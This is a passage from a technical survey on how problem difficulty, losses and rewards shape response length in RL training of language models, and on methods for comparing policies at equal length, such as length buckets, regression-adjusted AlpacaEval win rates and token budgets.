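Fatemi and colleagues kept the reward constant by choosing problems that their model could not solve. The choice of problems also affects response length in ordinary training, even when the answer checker and the loss formula stay the same. An experimenter can therefore mistake the effect of new problems for the effect of a change in the reward or loss.

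### How difficulty enters the update

A hard problem yields more wrong answers, but GRPO's advantages sum to zero, so the wrong answers carry no more weight in total than the correct ones. If rewards are 0 or 1 and $k$ of $N$ responses are correct, the correct responses' advantages add up to $\sqrt{k(N-k)}$, which follows from a formula that Fatemi and colleagues derive. In a group of eight, this total is 2.65 if one or seven responses are correct, and 0 if all or none are.

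For given lengths, the share of wrong answers therefore changes only how strongly training pushes on length. Under the crude policy, the direction of the push still depends on whether the correct or the wrong answers to a problem are longer on average. The relevant average is the harmonic mean with GRPO's divisor and the ordinary mean with a constant divisor. The last two columns of the table below show the direction under each divisor for two invented problems.

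| Problem | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Own length | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | six of 400 tokens | two of 800 | shorter | shorter |
| Hard | two of 1,000 tokens | three of 500, three of 2,000 | longer | shorter |

With GRPO's divisor, replacing the easy problem with the hard one makes training favor longer responses instead of shorter ones. A new reward could have the same effect. The table also shows that an experimenter who compared the two losses only on easy problems would see no difference in direction.

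### Growth on problems the model already solves

In *Anti-Length Shift*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked prompts for which every sampled response was correct at the start of training. The GRPO advantages for these responses were therefore zero, and because the researchers used no KL penalty against a reference model, the prompts should have produced no gradient. Responses to these prompts still grew longer during training, on both the training and test splits. Responses also grew longer when the researchers fine-tuned the same base model on example solutions. The researchers report the growth as curves, and their description of the analysis doesn't name the base model or give the number of prompts.

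The advantages stay at zero only while every response stays correct, and Wu, Chen and colleagues do not report whether they all did. Their main experiments sample 32 responses per prompt. If the model solves a prompt 98% of the time, there is a 52% chance that all 32 responses are correct and the prompt appears fully solved. In a later sample of 32, there is a 48% chance that at least one response is wrong. A single wrong response among 32 gets an advantage of −5.57, so some of the training prompts may have occasionally contributed large gradients.

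The test prompts avoid this problem because they never enter an update, whether the model solves them or not. The growth on them must have come from training on other prompts, but this does not explain why the model wrote more on those prompts. The same weights produce every response, so a model that learns to write longer responses to hard problems may also write longer ones to easy problems. It could have learned this because longer attempts at hard problems succeed more often, or because the length divisor weakens the penalty on long failures. The fine-tuned model had no reward or advantages, so carry-over to test prompts does not require reinforcement learning.

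To explain the carry-over, Wu, Chen and colleagues counted about fifty "reasoning words", such as "wait", "however" and "hmm". The count rose on test problems that the model always solved, and rose more on those it solved at most 60% of the time. They conclude that training on hard problems leads the model to use these words everywhere, and that each one tends to start another stretch of reasoning. But the list also includes "then", "let", "some" and "therefore", which are common in mathematical text. If responses doubled in length with no change of style, the count would double too, so a rate per thousand tokens would be more informative.

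The missing control is a run without the hard problems. If carry-over from them caused the growth, responses to the solved prompts should stay about the same length in that run. Training on the hard problems with and without the length divisor would also show whether the loss caused the model to write longer responses.

### How far length habits spread

Training on a few problems can change response length on thousands of problems outside the training set. Fatemi and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with PPO on eight problems from MATH. Mean response length fell from 12,104 tokens to 6,752 on AIME 2024, and from 2,597 to 821 on 3,018 multiple-choice questions about science and engineering.

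Wu, Chen and colleagues used the same kind of carry-over to shorten responses. When all 32 responses to a prompt are correct, their method truncates any that exceed the group's mean length by more than three standard deviations, if this removes at least 32 tokens, and then rescores them. If the cut removes the final answer, the response fails and its advantage drops from 0 to −5.57. The method cut fewer than 0.5% of responses, but the researchers credit it with shortening responses across all problems.

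In their own ablation, the cuts played a smaller role. The same 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 15,498 tokens on AIME 2024 before training, 5,151 after training with the cuts and 6,879 after training without them. About 83% of the reduction therefore occurred without the cuts. Both runs limited training responses to about 8,000 tokens, roughly half the model's original average on AIME, and that limit may explain most of the reduction.

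Like the reward, the loss affected response length on these unseen problems. When the researchers kept the cuts but weighted all tokens equally instead of dividing by response length, the average AIME response grew from 5,151 to 6,334 tokens.

### Training only on easy or hard problems

Xiao, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Fast-Slow Thinking for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning*, varied problem difficulty within one dataset, Geometry 3K. They sorted its problems by how often Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images and text, solved them in eight attempts. About 35% were easy (solved at least 75% of the time), 40% were hard (solved at most 25% of the time) and the rest were medium. They ran GRPO on each group separately. Training on hard problems made responses significantly longer, and training on easy ones made them shorter.

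The table gives accuracy before training on test problems of each difficulty, and the change in percentage points after training on each group.

| Test problems | Before training | Trained on easy | Trained on medium | Trained on hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 72.7% | +3.6 | +6.8 | −4.5 |
| Medium | 33.9% | +7.6 | +10.5 | +11.8 |
| Hard | 5.5% | +5.4 | +6.4 | +9.6 |

The model trained on hard problems gained 9.6 points on hard problems, and longer reasoning may have helped. But the model trained on easy problems gained 5.4 points on hard problems with shorter responses, so more than half of the 9.6-point gain did not require extra length. The model trained on hard problems did worse on easy problems than it had before training.

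Xiao and colleagues attribute the growth in response length to the length divisor, because hard problems produce more wrong answers. But they did not train without the divisor, and a larger number of wrong answers does not increase the total weight of wrong answers. Their explanation also requires wrong answers to have a lower harmonic mean length than correct ones, and they do not report separate lengths for correct and wrong answers during these runs. Responses would also grow longer if longer attempts at hard problems were more often correct.

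The full method adds a length term to the reward, and with this term even the order of the problems affected response length. Responses averaged 176 tokens over three benchmarks when training left out easy problems in the first half and hard ones in the second, and 266 tokens with the reverse order. The reward formula was the same in both cases, but its length term compares each response with the average length in its batch and treats the most complex fifth of the batch differently. Changing the order of the problems therefore changed the rewards that responses received.

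Training on hard problems does not necessarily lengthen responses. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes training Qwen2.5-Math models with GRPO on problems of different difficulty and, in some runs, on a single problem. Training on easy problems strengthened internal features linked to direct calculation and made responses shorter. The effect of hard problems depended on which rare successes the checker rewarded. For one geometry problem, a rewarded response contained only the boxed answer. Reinforcing such a lucky guess would shorten responses, while rewarding a long and careful solution could lengthen them.

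### Sets of problems on which length fell

Fatemi and colleagues expected hard problems to lengthen responses because most attempts at them earn negative rewards. They trained a model on three sets of four AIME 2024 problems, on which its initial accuracy was 37.5%, 25% and 16%. Responses got shorter as accuracy rose on all three sets, under both PPO and GRPO.

This result fits the researchers' account less well than they suggest. Under PPO, a correct answer earned +1 and a wrong answer in the required box earned −0.5, so the average reward stays negative until the model solves at least a third of its attempts. Two of the problem sets started below that level. If a negative average reward makes responses longer, responses on those two sets should have lengthened at first. However, the researchers smoothed their curves over 50 steps, which could hide a brief rise.

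Responses became shorter under both algorithms, so the cause was probably something the two runs shared. Long attempts may have failed more often, or the model may have learned the answers to the four problems it saw repeatedly and stopped including the reasoning. Measuring length on unseen problems of the same difficulty would help distinguish these explanations. Every problem set was at least occasionally solvable, so the results provide little evidence about the unsolvable problems on which PPO had lengthened responses.

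Bounhar, Abdine and colleagues (2025) argue in *Shorter but not Worse* that training without easy problems makes responses longer. Developers often filter these problems out because groups with only correct answers give GRPO no gradient. The researchers kept moderately easy problems, gave them extra weight and trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking with GRPO and a reward for correctness alone. Average length over six benchmarks fell from 11,491 tokens to 6,270.

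The researchers reason that hard problems teach the model to associate reward with long responses. But GRPO compares a response only with others to the same prompt, so a 10,000-token solution to a hard problem gains nothing from being longer than a 1,000-token solution to an easy one. The researchers also did not train on a set without the easy problems, so their result does not show that the easy problems caused the reduction.

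The token limit is a strong alternative explanation, because training cut responses off at 16,384 tokens and more than 15% of them hit that limit early on. The table orders the benchmarks by mean response length before training, in tokens.

| Benchmark | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Plus (school mathematics) | 1,792 | 2,124 | +19% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 2,074 | 2,013 | −3% |
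| MATH-500 | 5,466 | 3,575 | −35% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 8,882 | 6,926 | −22% |
| AIME 2025 | 21,090 | 10,604 | −50% |
| Omni-MATH-Hard (olympiad problems) | 29,642 | 12,380 | −58% |

The largest reductions came on the two benchmarks where responses had averaged more than the limit. Responses to school mathematics became longer, which suggests that easy problems had not taught the model a general habit of brevity. A second stage of training supports the same conclusion, since average length fell again, to 5,712 tokens, after Bounhar and colleagues switched to harder problems with the same limit.

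### Adding mathematics to a visual dataset

Liu, Yin and colleagues changed the problems under two losses, GSPO and LUSPO, which allows a check for interaction between the problems and the loss. On ViRL39K alone, their vision-language model's responses shrank under GSPO but not under LUSPO. When the researchers added DAPO-MATH-17K, with a blank image attached to each text problem, responses grew under GSPO and were again longer under LUSPO. Whether responses grew therefore depended on both the problems and the loss.

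The researchers attribute the reversal to the more complex reasoning that the added problems require. But those problems also cover a different subject from ViRL39K, have no informative image, and always have a whole-number answer, so difficulty is only one possible cause. The longer responses did little to improve accuracy on visual tasks. Under GSPO, average accuracy over six visual benchmarks was 43.6% with or without the mathematics problems.

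### What to hold fixed and what to record

A comparison of losses or rewards should use the same prompts in the same order. Training programs that filter prompts by solve rate can break this condition without the experimenter noticing. If the model learns faster with one loss, the filter discards more easy prompts in that run and the model trains on harder ones. Storing the list of prompts from one run and replaying it in the other would prevent this.

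Length should also be measured on a fixed set of test prompts. Xiao and colleagues report that, before any training, Qwen2.5-VL averaged 318 tokens on the easy test problems in Geometry 3K and 412 on the hard ones. Length on the training prompts could therefore differ by 30% between an easy and a hard run before the first update. The test set should include problems that the model already solves, and their solve rates should be measured again at each checkpoint.

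The average lengths of correct and wrong answers across all prompts may not show whether training favours longer or shorter responses. On AIME 2024, Fatemi and colleagues found that the correct answers of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B averaged 7,462 tokens and its wrong ones 14,269. Differences in difficulty between problems could explain much of that gap. Suppose a model attempts an easy problem and a hard problem ten times each. It solves the easy one nine times, with correct answers of 320 tokens and a wrong one of 300. It solves the hard one once, with a correct answer of 1,100 tokens and wrong ones of 1,000. Across both problems, its correct answers average 398 tokens and its wrong ones 930, yet on each problem the correct answers are longer, so both losses push towards longer responses.

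Experimenters should therefore log, for each prompt, the solve rate, the length of every correct and wrong answer, and whether the token limit cut it off. They could then use one stored batch to calculate, before training begins, how each divisor would push the crude policy. If both divisors push the same way, even a large change in length is weak evidence of whether the divisor was needed. Prompts on which they push in opposite directions would test the loss more sensitively.

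## Comparing policies at equal length

An experimenter can learn what makes responses longer by changing the reward, the loss or the problems. Comparing two policies at equal length instead tests whether the better policy is still better when its responses are no longer than the other's. If PPO doubles response length and its whole lead over the SFT model disappears at equal length, the extra length could still have come from the reward model, the KL penalty or a divisor in the loss. The comparison only shows how much of the improvement accompanied the extra length.

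### Sorting responses into length buckets

Singhal and colleagues sorted the responses of the SFT model and the PPO policy by length into 20-token buckets. In each bucket, they subtracted the SFT model's average reward from the PPO policy's. They averaged these differences, weighting each bucket by the number of responses it held from both policies, and called the result the non-length reward gain. Dividing it by the total gain gives the share of the improvement that PPO achieved without moving responses into longer buckets.

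Suppose an SFT model writes 80% short responses, with a reward of 0, and 20% long ones, with a reward of 1. PPO reverses these shares and raises the reward in each length bucket by 0.1. The average reward rises from 0.2 to $0.2\times0.1+0.8\times1.1=0.9$, a total gain of 0.7. The gain within buckets is 0.1, so the ratio is 0.1/0.7, or about 14%. The other 0.6 comes from the shift towards long responses.

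If both policies supply the same number of responses, this split is exact. With $p_b$ and $q_b$ as the shares of SFT and PPO responses in bucket $b$, and $R_b$ and $R'_b$ as their average rewards, the total gain is

$$\sum_b q_bR'_b-\sum_b p_bR_b=\sum_b\frac{p_b+q_b}{2}\,(R'_b-R_b)+\sum_b(q_b-p_b)\,\frac{R_b+R'_b}{2}.$$

The first sum on the right is the non-length gain, and the second is the gain from the shift in length.

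| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward gain, standard PPO | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Non-length gain, standard PPO | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Ratio, standard PPO | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Ratio, PPO with high KL coefficient | 15.1% | 56.5% | 19.1% |

On WebGPT, standard PPO raised the reward almost entirely by making responses longer. But PPO had more than doubled the average length there, so few length buckets held many responses from both the SFT model and the PPO policy. A bucket with no SFT responses adds nothing to the average difference, and one with three SFT responses and 97 from PPO is weighted as 100 responses even though its SFT average comes from only three. Stack had the same problem. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on the policies they had trained with triple the KL coefficient, whose lengths stayed closer to the SFT model's on WebGPT.

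The ratio on WebGPT then rose from 2.0% to 15.1%, mostly because the total gain fell from 0.82 to 0.20. The non-length gain rose only from 0.02 to 0.03. The 0.20 figure is uncertain, because the average rewards that the paper lists elsewhere (−0.45 for the SFT model and −0.06 for the high-KL policy) imply a total gain of 0.39 and a ratio of about 8%.

A non-length gain this small may still be an effect of length, since two responses in the same bucket can differ by up to 19 tokens. On WebGPT, standard PPO lengthened responses by 130 tokens, which raised reward by about 0.80, or 0.006 per token. If PPO's responses were on average five tokens longer than the SFT model's within the same bucket, the extra length alone would raise their reward by 0.03.

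The high ratio on Stack is hard to compare with the other two because the ratio depends on how much longer responses could get, as well as on what else PPO learned. Singhal and colleagues note that the SFT model's responses on Stack were already near the token limit, so PPO could gain little reward by making them longer. In the example above, if the limit let PPO raise the share of long responses only from 20% to 40%, the total gain would be 0.3 and the ratio 33%, even though the improvement in every bucket would still be 0.1.

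All these figures are reward-model scores. On WebGPT, the reward model strongly favoured long responses, so the 2.0% shows how PPO raised the score. Readers might still have found the longer responses better, or found an improvement at equal length that the scores did not reflect.

### Matching individual responses and whole policies

A stricter comparison keeps only pairs of responses to the same prompt that have nearly the same length. *reWordBench* (2025) compares an ordinary reward model with one trained to score altered inputs more consistently, and keeps pairs that differ in length by at most three tokens. Responses obtained with the more consistent model won 58% and 57% of these comparisons when the researchers used the reward models to choose the best of several samples, and 52% when they used the reward models for training.

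The strict limit left only 100 to 250 pairs per setting, which gives a win rate a standard error of 3 to 5 points. A win rate of 52% is therefore compatible with no difference, and 58% is convincing only with close to 250 pairs. If training had made a policy's responses much longer, even fewer pairs would remain.

Matching policies by average length is less wasteful. *ODIN* (2024) presents a reward model designed to separate length from quality, and compares policies by plotting score against average length. At lengths of 210 and above, the best ODIN policies scored higher than the best baseline policies. For human evaluation, the researchers picked policies with similar average lengths from each method. This removes any overall length advantage, but two policies with the same average can still differ in length on every prompt, for example if one writes long answers to easy questions and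 the other to hard ones.

### Adjusting win rates by regression

Regression keeps every comparison and estimates how much length contributed to people's preferences. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used it in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, where they trained models with PPO to summarize Reddit posts. They fitted a logistic regression to predict people's preferences from the policy that wrote the summary and the logarithm of the ratio of the summary's length to the reference summary's length. Setting that logarithm to zero gave the expected preference at equal length.

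The adjustment lowered the preference for the trained models over human-written summaries by about 5 points. People would still prefer the summaries of the largest, 6.7-billion-parameter model about 65% of the time. Length explained about a third of this model's lead over a supervised model of the same size. Overlap was less of a problem here than on WebGPT because the researchers had kept only posts whose human-written summaries had 24 to 48 tokens.

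A year later, OpenAI researchers asked labelers to account for length themselves. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), labelers comparing a 100-token summary with a 200-token one imagined that the first had a budget of 100 tokens and the second a budget of 200, and chose the one that used its budget better. This method needs no regression, but it depends on labelers being able to imagine the budgets consistently.

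The best-known adjustment for chat models is length-controlled AlpacaEval. AlpacaEval compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with those of a baseline, a version of GPT-4, and a GPT-4 judge estimates the probability that each response is better. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, model the probability that model $m$ beats baseline $b$ on instruction $x$ as

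$$\mathrm{logistic}\!\left(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta\ell}{\mathrm{std}(\Delta\ell)}\right)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right),$$

where $\Delta\ell$ is the difference in length between the two responses. The terms in $\theta$ describe the models' general quality, $\gamma_x$ describes how hard the instruction is for the baseline, and $\psi$ describes how much that difficulty matters to each model. The tanh levels off, so going from slightly longer to much longer adds little.

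The length-controlled win rate is the average of the predictions over all instructions with the length term set to zero. For example, suppose a policy is no better than the baseline apart from length, $\phi=0.6$, and the instruction term is left out. When the policy's response is longer by one standard deviation of $\Delta\ell$, the length term is $0.6\times\tanh(1)=0.46$ and the policy wins 61% of the time. Setting the length term to zero lowers this to 50%.

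The adjustment changes rankings considerably. Before it, an open Mistral model that Snorkel had trained on preferences won 34.9% of comparisons with the baseline, while the June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose responses were less than half as long, won 15.8%. After it, the Mistral model won 30.0% and GPT-4 won 30.2%. Open models trained with RLHF lost the most ranks.

Dubois and colleagues checked the result against Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous models in live conversations. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the improvement has a p-value of 0.07 and could be due to chance. A simpler method reached 0.95. It averages the win rate on instructions where the model wrote more than the baseline with the win rate on instructions where it wrote less.

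Asking the baseline model to be concise or detailed also had less effect on the length-controlled win rate than on the ordinary one. Against the model's own standard responses, the ordinary rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while the length-controlled rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. The length-controlled rate probably should not be constant, because a concise answer can leave out something the user needed.

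### Where the adjustment fails

Regression needs overlap in length as much as bucketing does. If a policy's responses were longer than the baseline's by nearly the same amount on every instruction, the tanh would be close to 1 and the length term would be nearly constant. A high quality term with no length term would then fit the same wins equally well. Dubois and colleagues penalize large values of $\phi$, so the fit would favour that solution, and the policy would keep a win rate that resulted from length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) observes that AlpacaEval does not check for overlap, and suggests prompting models for shorter or longer answers where it is missing.

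*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) shows that length-controlled win rates can still vary with response length. For one model trained to follow length limits, built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the target length.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, criticize the adjustment more broadly and propose replacing the baseline's responses instead. Their benchmark, AdapAlpaca, has five sets of GPT-4 answers, each spanning a 200-word range of lengths, and compares each response with the answer in the same length range. They tested both methods on responses that GPT-4 wrote under three prompts. The table gives win rates in percent.

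| Prompt | People, original baseline | Length-controlled AlpacaEval | People, matched baseline | AdapAlpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

Hu and colleagues compare the second column of figures with the first, find gaps of 7 to 24 points, and conclude that length-controlled win rates are unreliable. But the human ratings in the first column compare responses of unequal length, while the adjusted rate estimates what would happen at equal length, so a working adjustment should produce a gap. The ratings against length-matched baselines are a fairer standard. Measured against those, the errors are 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points, and the last is still large. The two methods also equalize length differently. AdapAlpaca shortens the baseline to match a concise response,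 whereas the regression estimates how the model would do if it wrote as much as the original baseline.

The same researchers measured how much of the gain from training remains when responses are compared at equal length. They tested three sizes of TÜLU 2, a family of open models, before and after DPO training on preference pairs. The training lengthened responses by about 40%. The last two columns show the gain under AdapAlpaca divided by the gain under ordinary AlpacaEval, first with gains in percentage points and then in log-odds.

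| Model size | Gain, AlpacaEval | Gain, AdapAlpaca | Share left, points | Share left, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 4.73 | 3.20 | 68% | 53% |
| 13B | 6.47 | 5.10 | 79% | 56% |
| 70B | 8.33 | 6.96 | 84% | 67% |

More than half of the gain remains whether it is measured in percentage points or in odds, but the exact share differs between the two scales. This is because all the models win more often against the matched baselines, and when win rates are low, the same improvement in odds adds more percentage points if the starting win rate is higher.

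AdapAlpaca matches each policy's responses with GPT-4 answers of similar length, but it does not match the two policies' lengths with each other. At 13B, responses averaged 193 words before DPO and 277 after it, so many of them must have moved from the first word range to the second, where GPT-4's answers are longer and may be harder or easier to beat. The difference between the two win rates is therefore not quite the gain from DPO at equal length.

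### Judges differ in their response to length

An adjustment that Dubois and colleagues fitted to one judge may not suit another. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) had five models judge 50 pairs of answers. The longer answer in each pair expanded on the shorter one and was about 2.8 times as long, and an unbiased judge should have called a tie. He measured bias as the share of pairs in which a judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. The result was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4.

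With 50 pairs the standard error can be as high as 0.14, so the last two judges may have no preference. When the shorter answer was a truncated version of a complete one, the five judges chose the complete answer in 88% to 100% of cases, so none of them simply favored shorter answers or ignored length.

Formatting mattered more. Four of the judges strongly preferred an answer in markdown (with headings, lists and bold type) to the same content in plain prose, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. If training teaches a policy to write longer and more heavily formatted answers, adjusting for length may not remove the benefit of formatting from the estimate of quality.

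A judge may also become less accurate as responses get longer. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) tested four judges on six datasets and found that accuracy generally fell with length on three of them but showed no such common pattern on the other three. Random errors pull a win rate towards 50%. If one policy is better in 70% of pairs, a judge that is right 80% of the time gives it a win rate of 62%, and one that is right 65% of the time gives it 56%. The same real advantage can therefore look smaller among long responses, even when both policies' responses are equally long.

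Researchers now sometimes report several versions of the comparison. Weng and colleagues scored their policies on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard-v2 with and without length as a feature in the model that combines the judge's decisions. They kept the responses and decisions fixed, so only adjusting for length could change the scores. Their length-controlled policy stayed close in score to the policy trained on quality alone, and ahead of two other methods of length control. They also repeated the evaluation with a second judge.

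### Equal token budgets for reasoning models

When a program checks the answers, a judge's preference for longer responses can't distort the result. Length still matters because generating tokens takes time and money, and a policy that solves more problems with twice as many tokens may be no improvement for someone on a fixed budget. The natural way to compare policies is by their accuracy at the same number of tokens, or by a curve of accuracy against length.

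Nohara and colleagues plotted accuracy against average response length for trained policies. They trained each starting model several times with the same data and number of steps, varying how strongly training favoured short responses. On many benchmarks, accuracy rose with length to a peak, then levelled off or fell. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 with the best length penalty, averaging about 6,600 tokens, and 19.5% without a penalty, averaging more than 12,000 tokens.

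DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B showed the peak on all four mathematics benchmarks and under three kinds of length control. The peak also appeared when that model was trained on programming problems. Qwen3-1.7B was a partial exception, because the policy trained without a penalty matched or slightly exceeded the best penalized one.

The peak on AIME 2024 is less certain than it appears, because a gap of 5.2 points amounts to one or two problems and picking the highest point of a sweep favours runs that scored well by chance. The consistency across benchmarks is better evidence. Policies with longer responses also used more computation over the same number of steps, since longer responses take more time to generate, so a comparison at equal training computation might favour the shorter ones further.

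Nohara and colleagues found that the most frequent answer among a model's samples kept becoming more accurate as length increased, even where single samples became less accurate. An invented example shows how both can happen. A policy with short responses solves one problem in 90% of its samples and a second in 20%, and gives the same wrong answer to the second in 50%. Its samples are right 55% of the time on average, and its most frequent answer is right only on the first problem. A policy with longer responses solves the two problems in 55% and 40% of its samples, and its mistakes are spread over many different answers. Its samples are right 47.5% of the time on average, but its most frequent answer is right on both problems.

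Which policy is better at equal length depends on how people use it. The short policy is better for a single answer, but the long one may be better for a majority vote. All the responses in a vote must also fit within the token budget. On AIME 2024, two responses from the best penalized version of Qwen3-4B-Base use about as many tokens as one from the unpenalized version.

### Truncating responses and training for a length

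An experimenter can equalize budgets by cutting off responses at a limit and counting the unfinished ones as wrong. This tests how often a policy finishes in time, and it is unfair to a policy that never trained under the limit. In Mu and colleagues' experiments on correct and wrong answers, for example, lowering the test limit to 8,192 tokens widened GRPO's lead over the untrained model by 5.26 points on AIME 2024, partly because the model had learned to finish within that limit during GRPO training.

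Training each policy for the target length avoids this, but the training method then affects the result. Li and colleagues compared ordinary GRPO with hard limits during training and with two penalties based on length relative to other responses. One penalty multiplies rewards by the same factor as in their RLHF experiment. The other lowers the reward for long correct answers and comes from the same source as one of the penalties in Nohara and colleagues' sweep. The table gives accuracy and, after the slash, mean length in tokens.

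| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 41.0% / 12,885 | 87.2% / 5,788 |
| Hard limit, 4,000 tokens | 32.5% / 3,419 | 86.5% / 1,438 |
| Hard limit, 8,000 tokens | 34.8% / 6,684 | 87.6% / 2,918 |
| Penalty on long correct answers, weak setting | 41.4% / 9,544 | 76.0% / 1,349 |
| Multiplicative factor | 44.0% / 8,760 | 88.7% / 2,405 |

On MATH-500, the 4,000-token limit and the penalty on long correct answers produced policies whose responses were nearly the same length, but their accuracy differed by 10.5 points. Length alone therefore does not determine accuracy at 1,400 tokens. Each point on Nohara and colleagues' curves likewise comes from a policy trained in a particular way, so the curves do not show what would happen if one of those policies wrote longer responses.

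Training a model toward a particular length can also change properties that an accuracy curve doesn't show. *Reward Bias Substitution* trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against a learned reward model and subtracted a penalty proportional to length from the reward, using four seeds per setting. The penalty shortened responses, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly, while its score on a multiple-choice test did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels.

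An evaluation based only on length and the multiple-choice score would have counted this as a success. The paper proves that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can distinguish such a substitution from a real improvement, and recommends measuring other properties on responses from the trained policies. It surveyed 30 published methods for removing biases, and none had reported the evidence this requires.

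### Length is itself a result of training

Each policy determines the lengths of its own responses, which depend on the prompt and on how the attempt goes, but buckets, matched pairs and regressions all treat length as if the experimenter had set it. On MATH-500, Fatemi and colleagues found that correct answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B averaged 3,518 tokens over 3,314 samples, and wrong answers averaged 11,519 tokens over 686 samples. Choosing this model's responses of around 3,500 tokens therefore gives mostly correct answers, probably to easier problems.

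Suppose training improves such a model and shortens its responses, and suppose half of the test problems are easy and half are hard. The figures are invented.

| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 95% correct, 3,000 tokens | 95% correct, 3,000 tokens |
| Hard problems | 40% correct, 11,000 tokens | 50% correct, 3,000 tokens |
| All problems | 67.5% correct | 72.5% correct |
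| Only responses of 3,000 tokens | 95% correct | 72.5% correct |

The trained model is at least as good on every problem and uses fewer tokens. At equal length it appears 22.5 points worse because the original model's responses of that length all come from easy problems. Statisticians call this conditioning on a post-treatment variable, because the comparison holds length fixed even though the treatment, here training, has changed it.

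The same thing can happen in Singhal and colleagues' length buckets, which pool all prompts. A 200-token SFT response on WebGPT probably answers a question that called for a long answer, while a PPO response of that length could be a reply to almost any question. The bias could go in either direction, depending on how the reward model scores responses to questions that call for long answers.

Comparing responses to the same prompt would fix the problem in the table's example, since the original model has no 3,000-token responses to hard problems. It would not work in every case. If the original model occasionally answered a hard problem in 3,000 tokens, those responses would be unusual, perhaps attempts where it found the solution immediately. They would be weak evidence of how well the model would do if it always had to be that brief.

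Dubois and colleagues show how much selection can distort a regression. They cut almost all of GPT-4's responses to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The ordinary win rate of this set was 3.7%. Short responses nearly always lost and full-length ones nearly always won, so a regression without a penalty on $\phi$ attributed the losses to length and gave an adjusted win rate of 25.9%. The penalty reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the ordinary rate. A policy that stops early on hard prompts would unintentionally produce a milder version of the same pattern.

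Researchers can avoid selection by changing a response's length instead of looking for another response of the right length. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) use a language model to rewrite responses to change one property, and measure how a reward model's score changes. Rewriting also changes other things, for example by correcting typing errors, so they rewrite twice. To measure the effect of length on a long response, they would shorten it, lengthen the shortened version, and compare the scores of the two rewritten texts. Both texts contain the rewriter's corrections, so the effects of those corrections cancel in the difference between the scores. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the length bias attributed to reward models may come from comparing responses that differ in other ways.

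Their proof assumes that the rewriter's unintended changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. This seems reasonable for turning a positive film review into a negative one, but less reasonable for length, because a rewriter must invent material to lengthen a text and can shorten it just by deleting. Lengthening also complicates comparisons between policies, because the rewriter supplies the added material, so a lengthened SFT response partly shows what the rewriter knows.

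### Improvements that need room

Matching response lengths exactly can still remove a real gain. In Li and colleagues' runs, the 4,000-token limit lowered scores by 8.5 points on AIME 2024 compared with ordinary GRPO, but by only 0.7 on MATH-500. Part of GRPO's gain on AIME 2024, the harder benchmark, required long responses, so an experimenter who tested only short policies would have missed it.

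Like the automatic judges, people rewarded length in Hu and colleagues' study. They preferred GPT-4's detailed responses to the baseline in 61.6% of comparisons and its concise ones in only 10.8%. Stiennon and colleagues found that training improved their summaries most in coverage, the amount of important information from the post that a summary contains. Covering more usually takes more words. Setting the length difference to zero therefore removes some of the credit for coverage as well as some of the credit for padding, and the regression has no term to separate the two.
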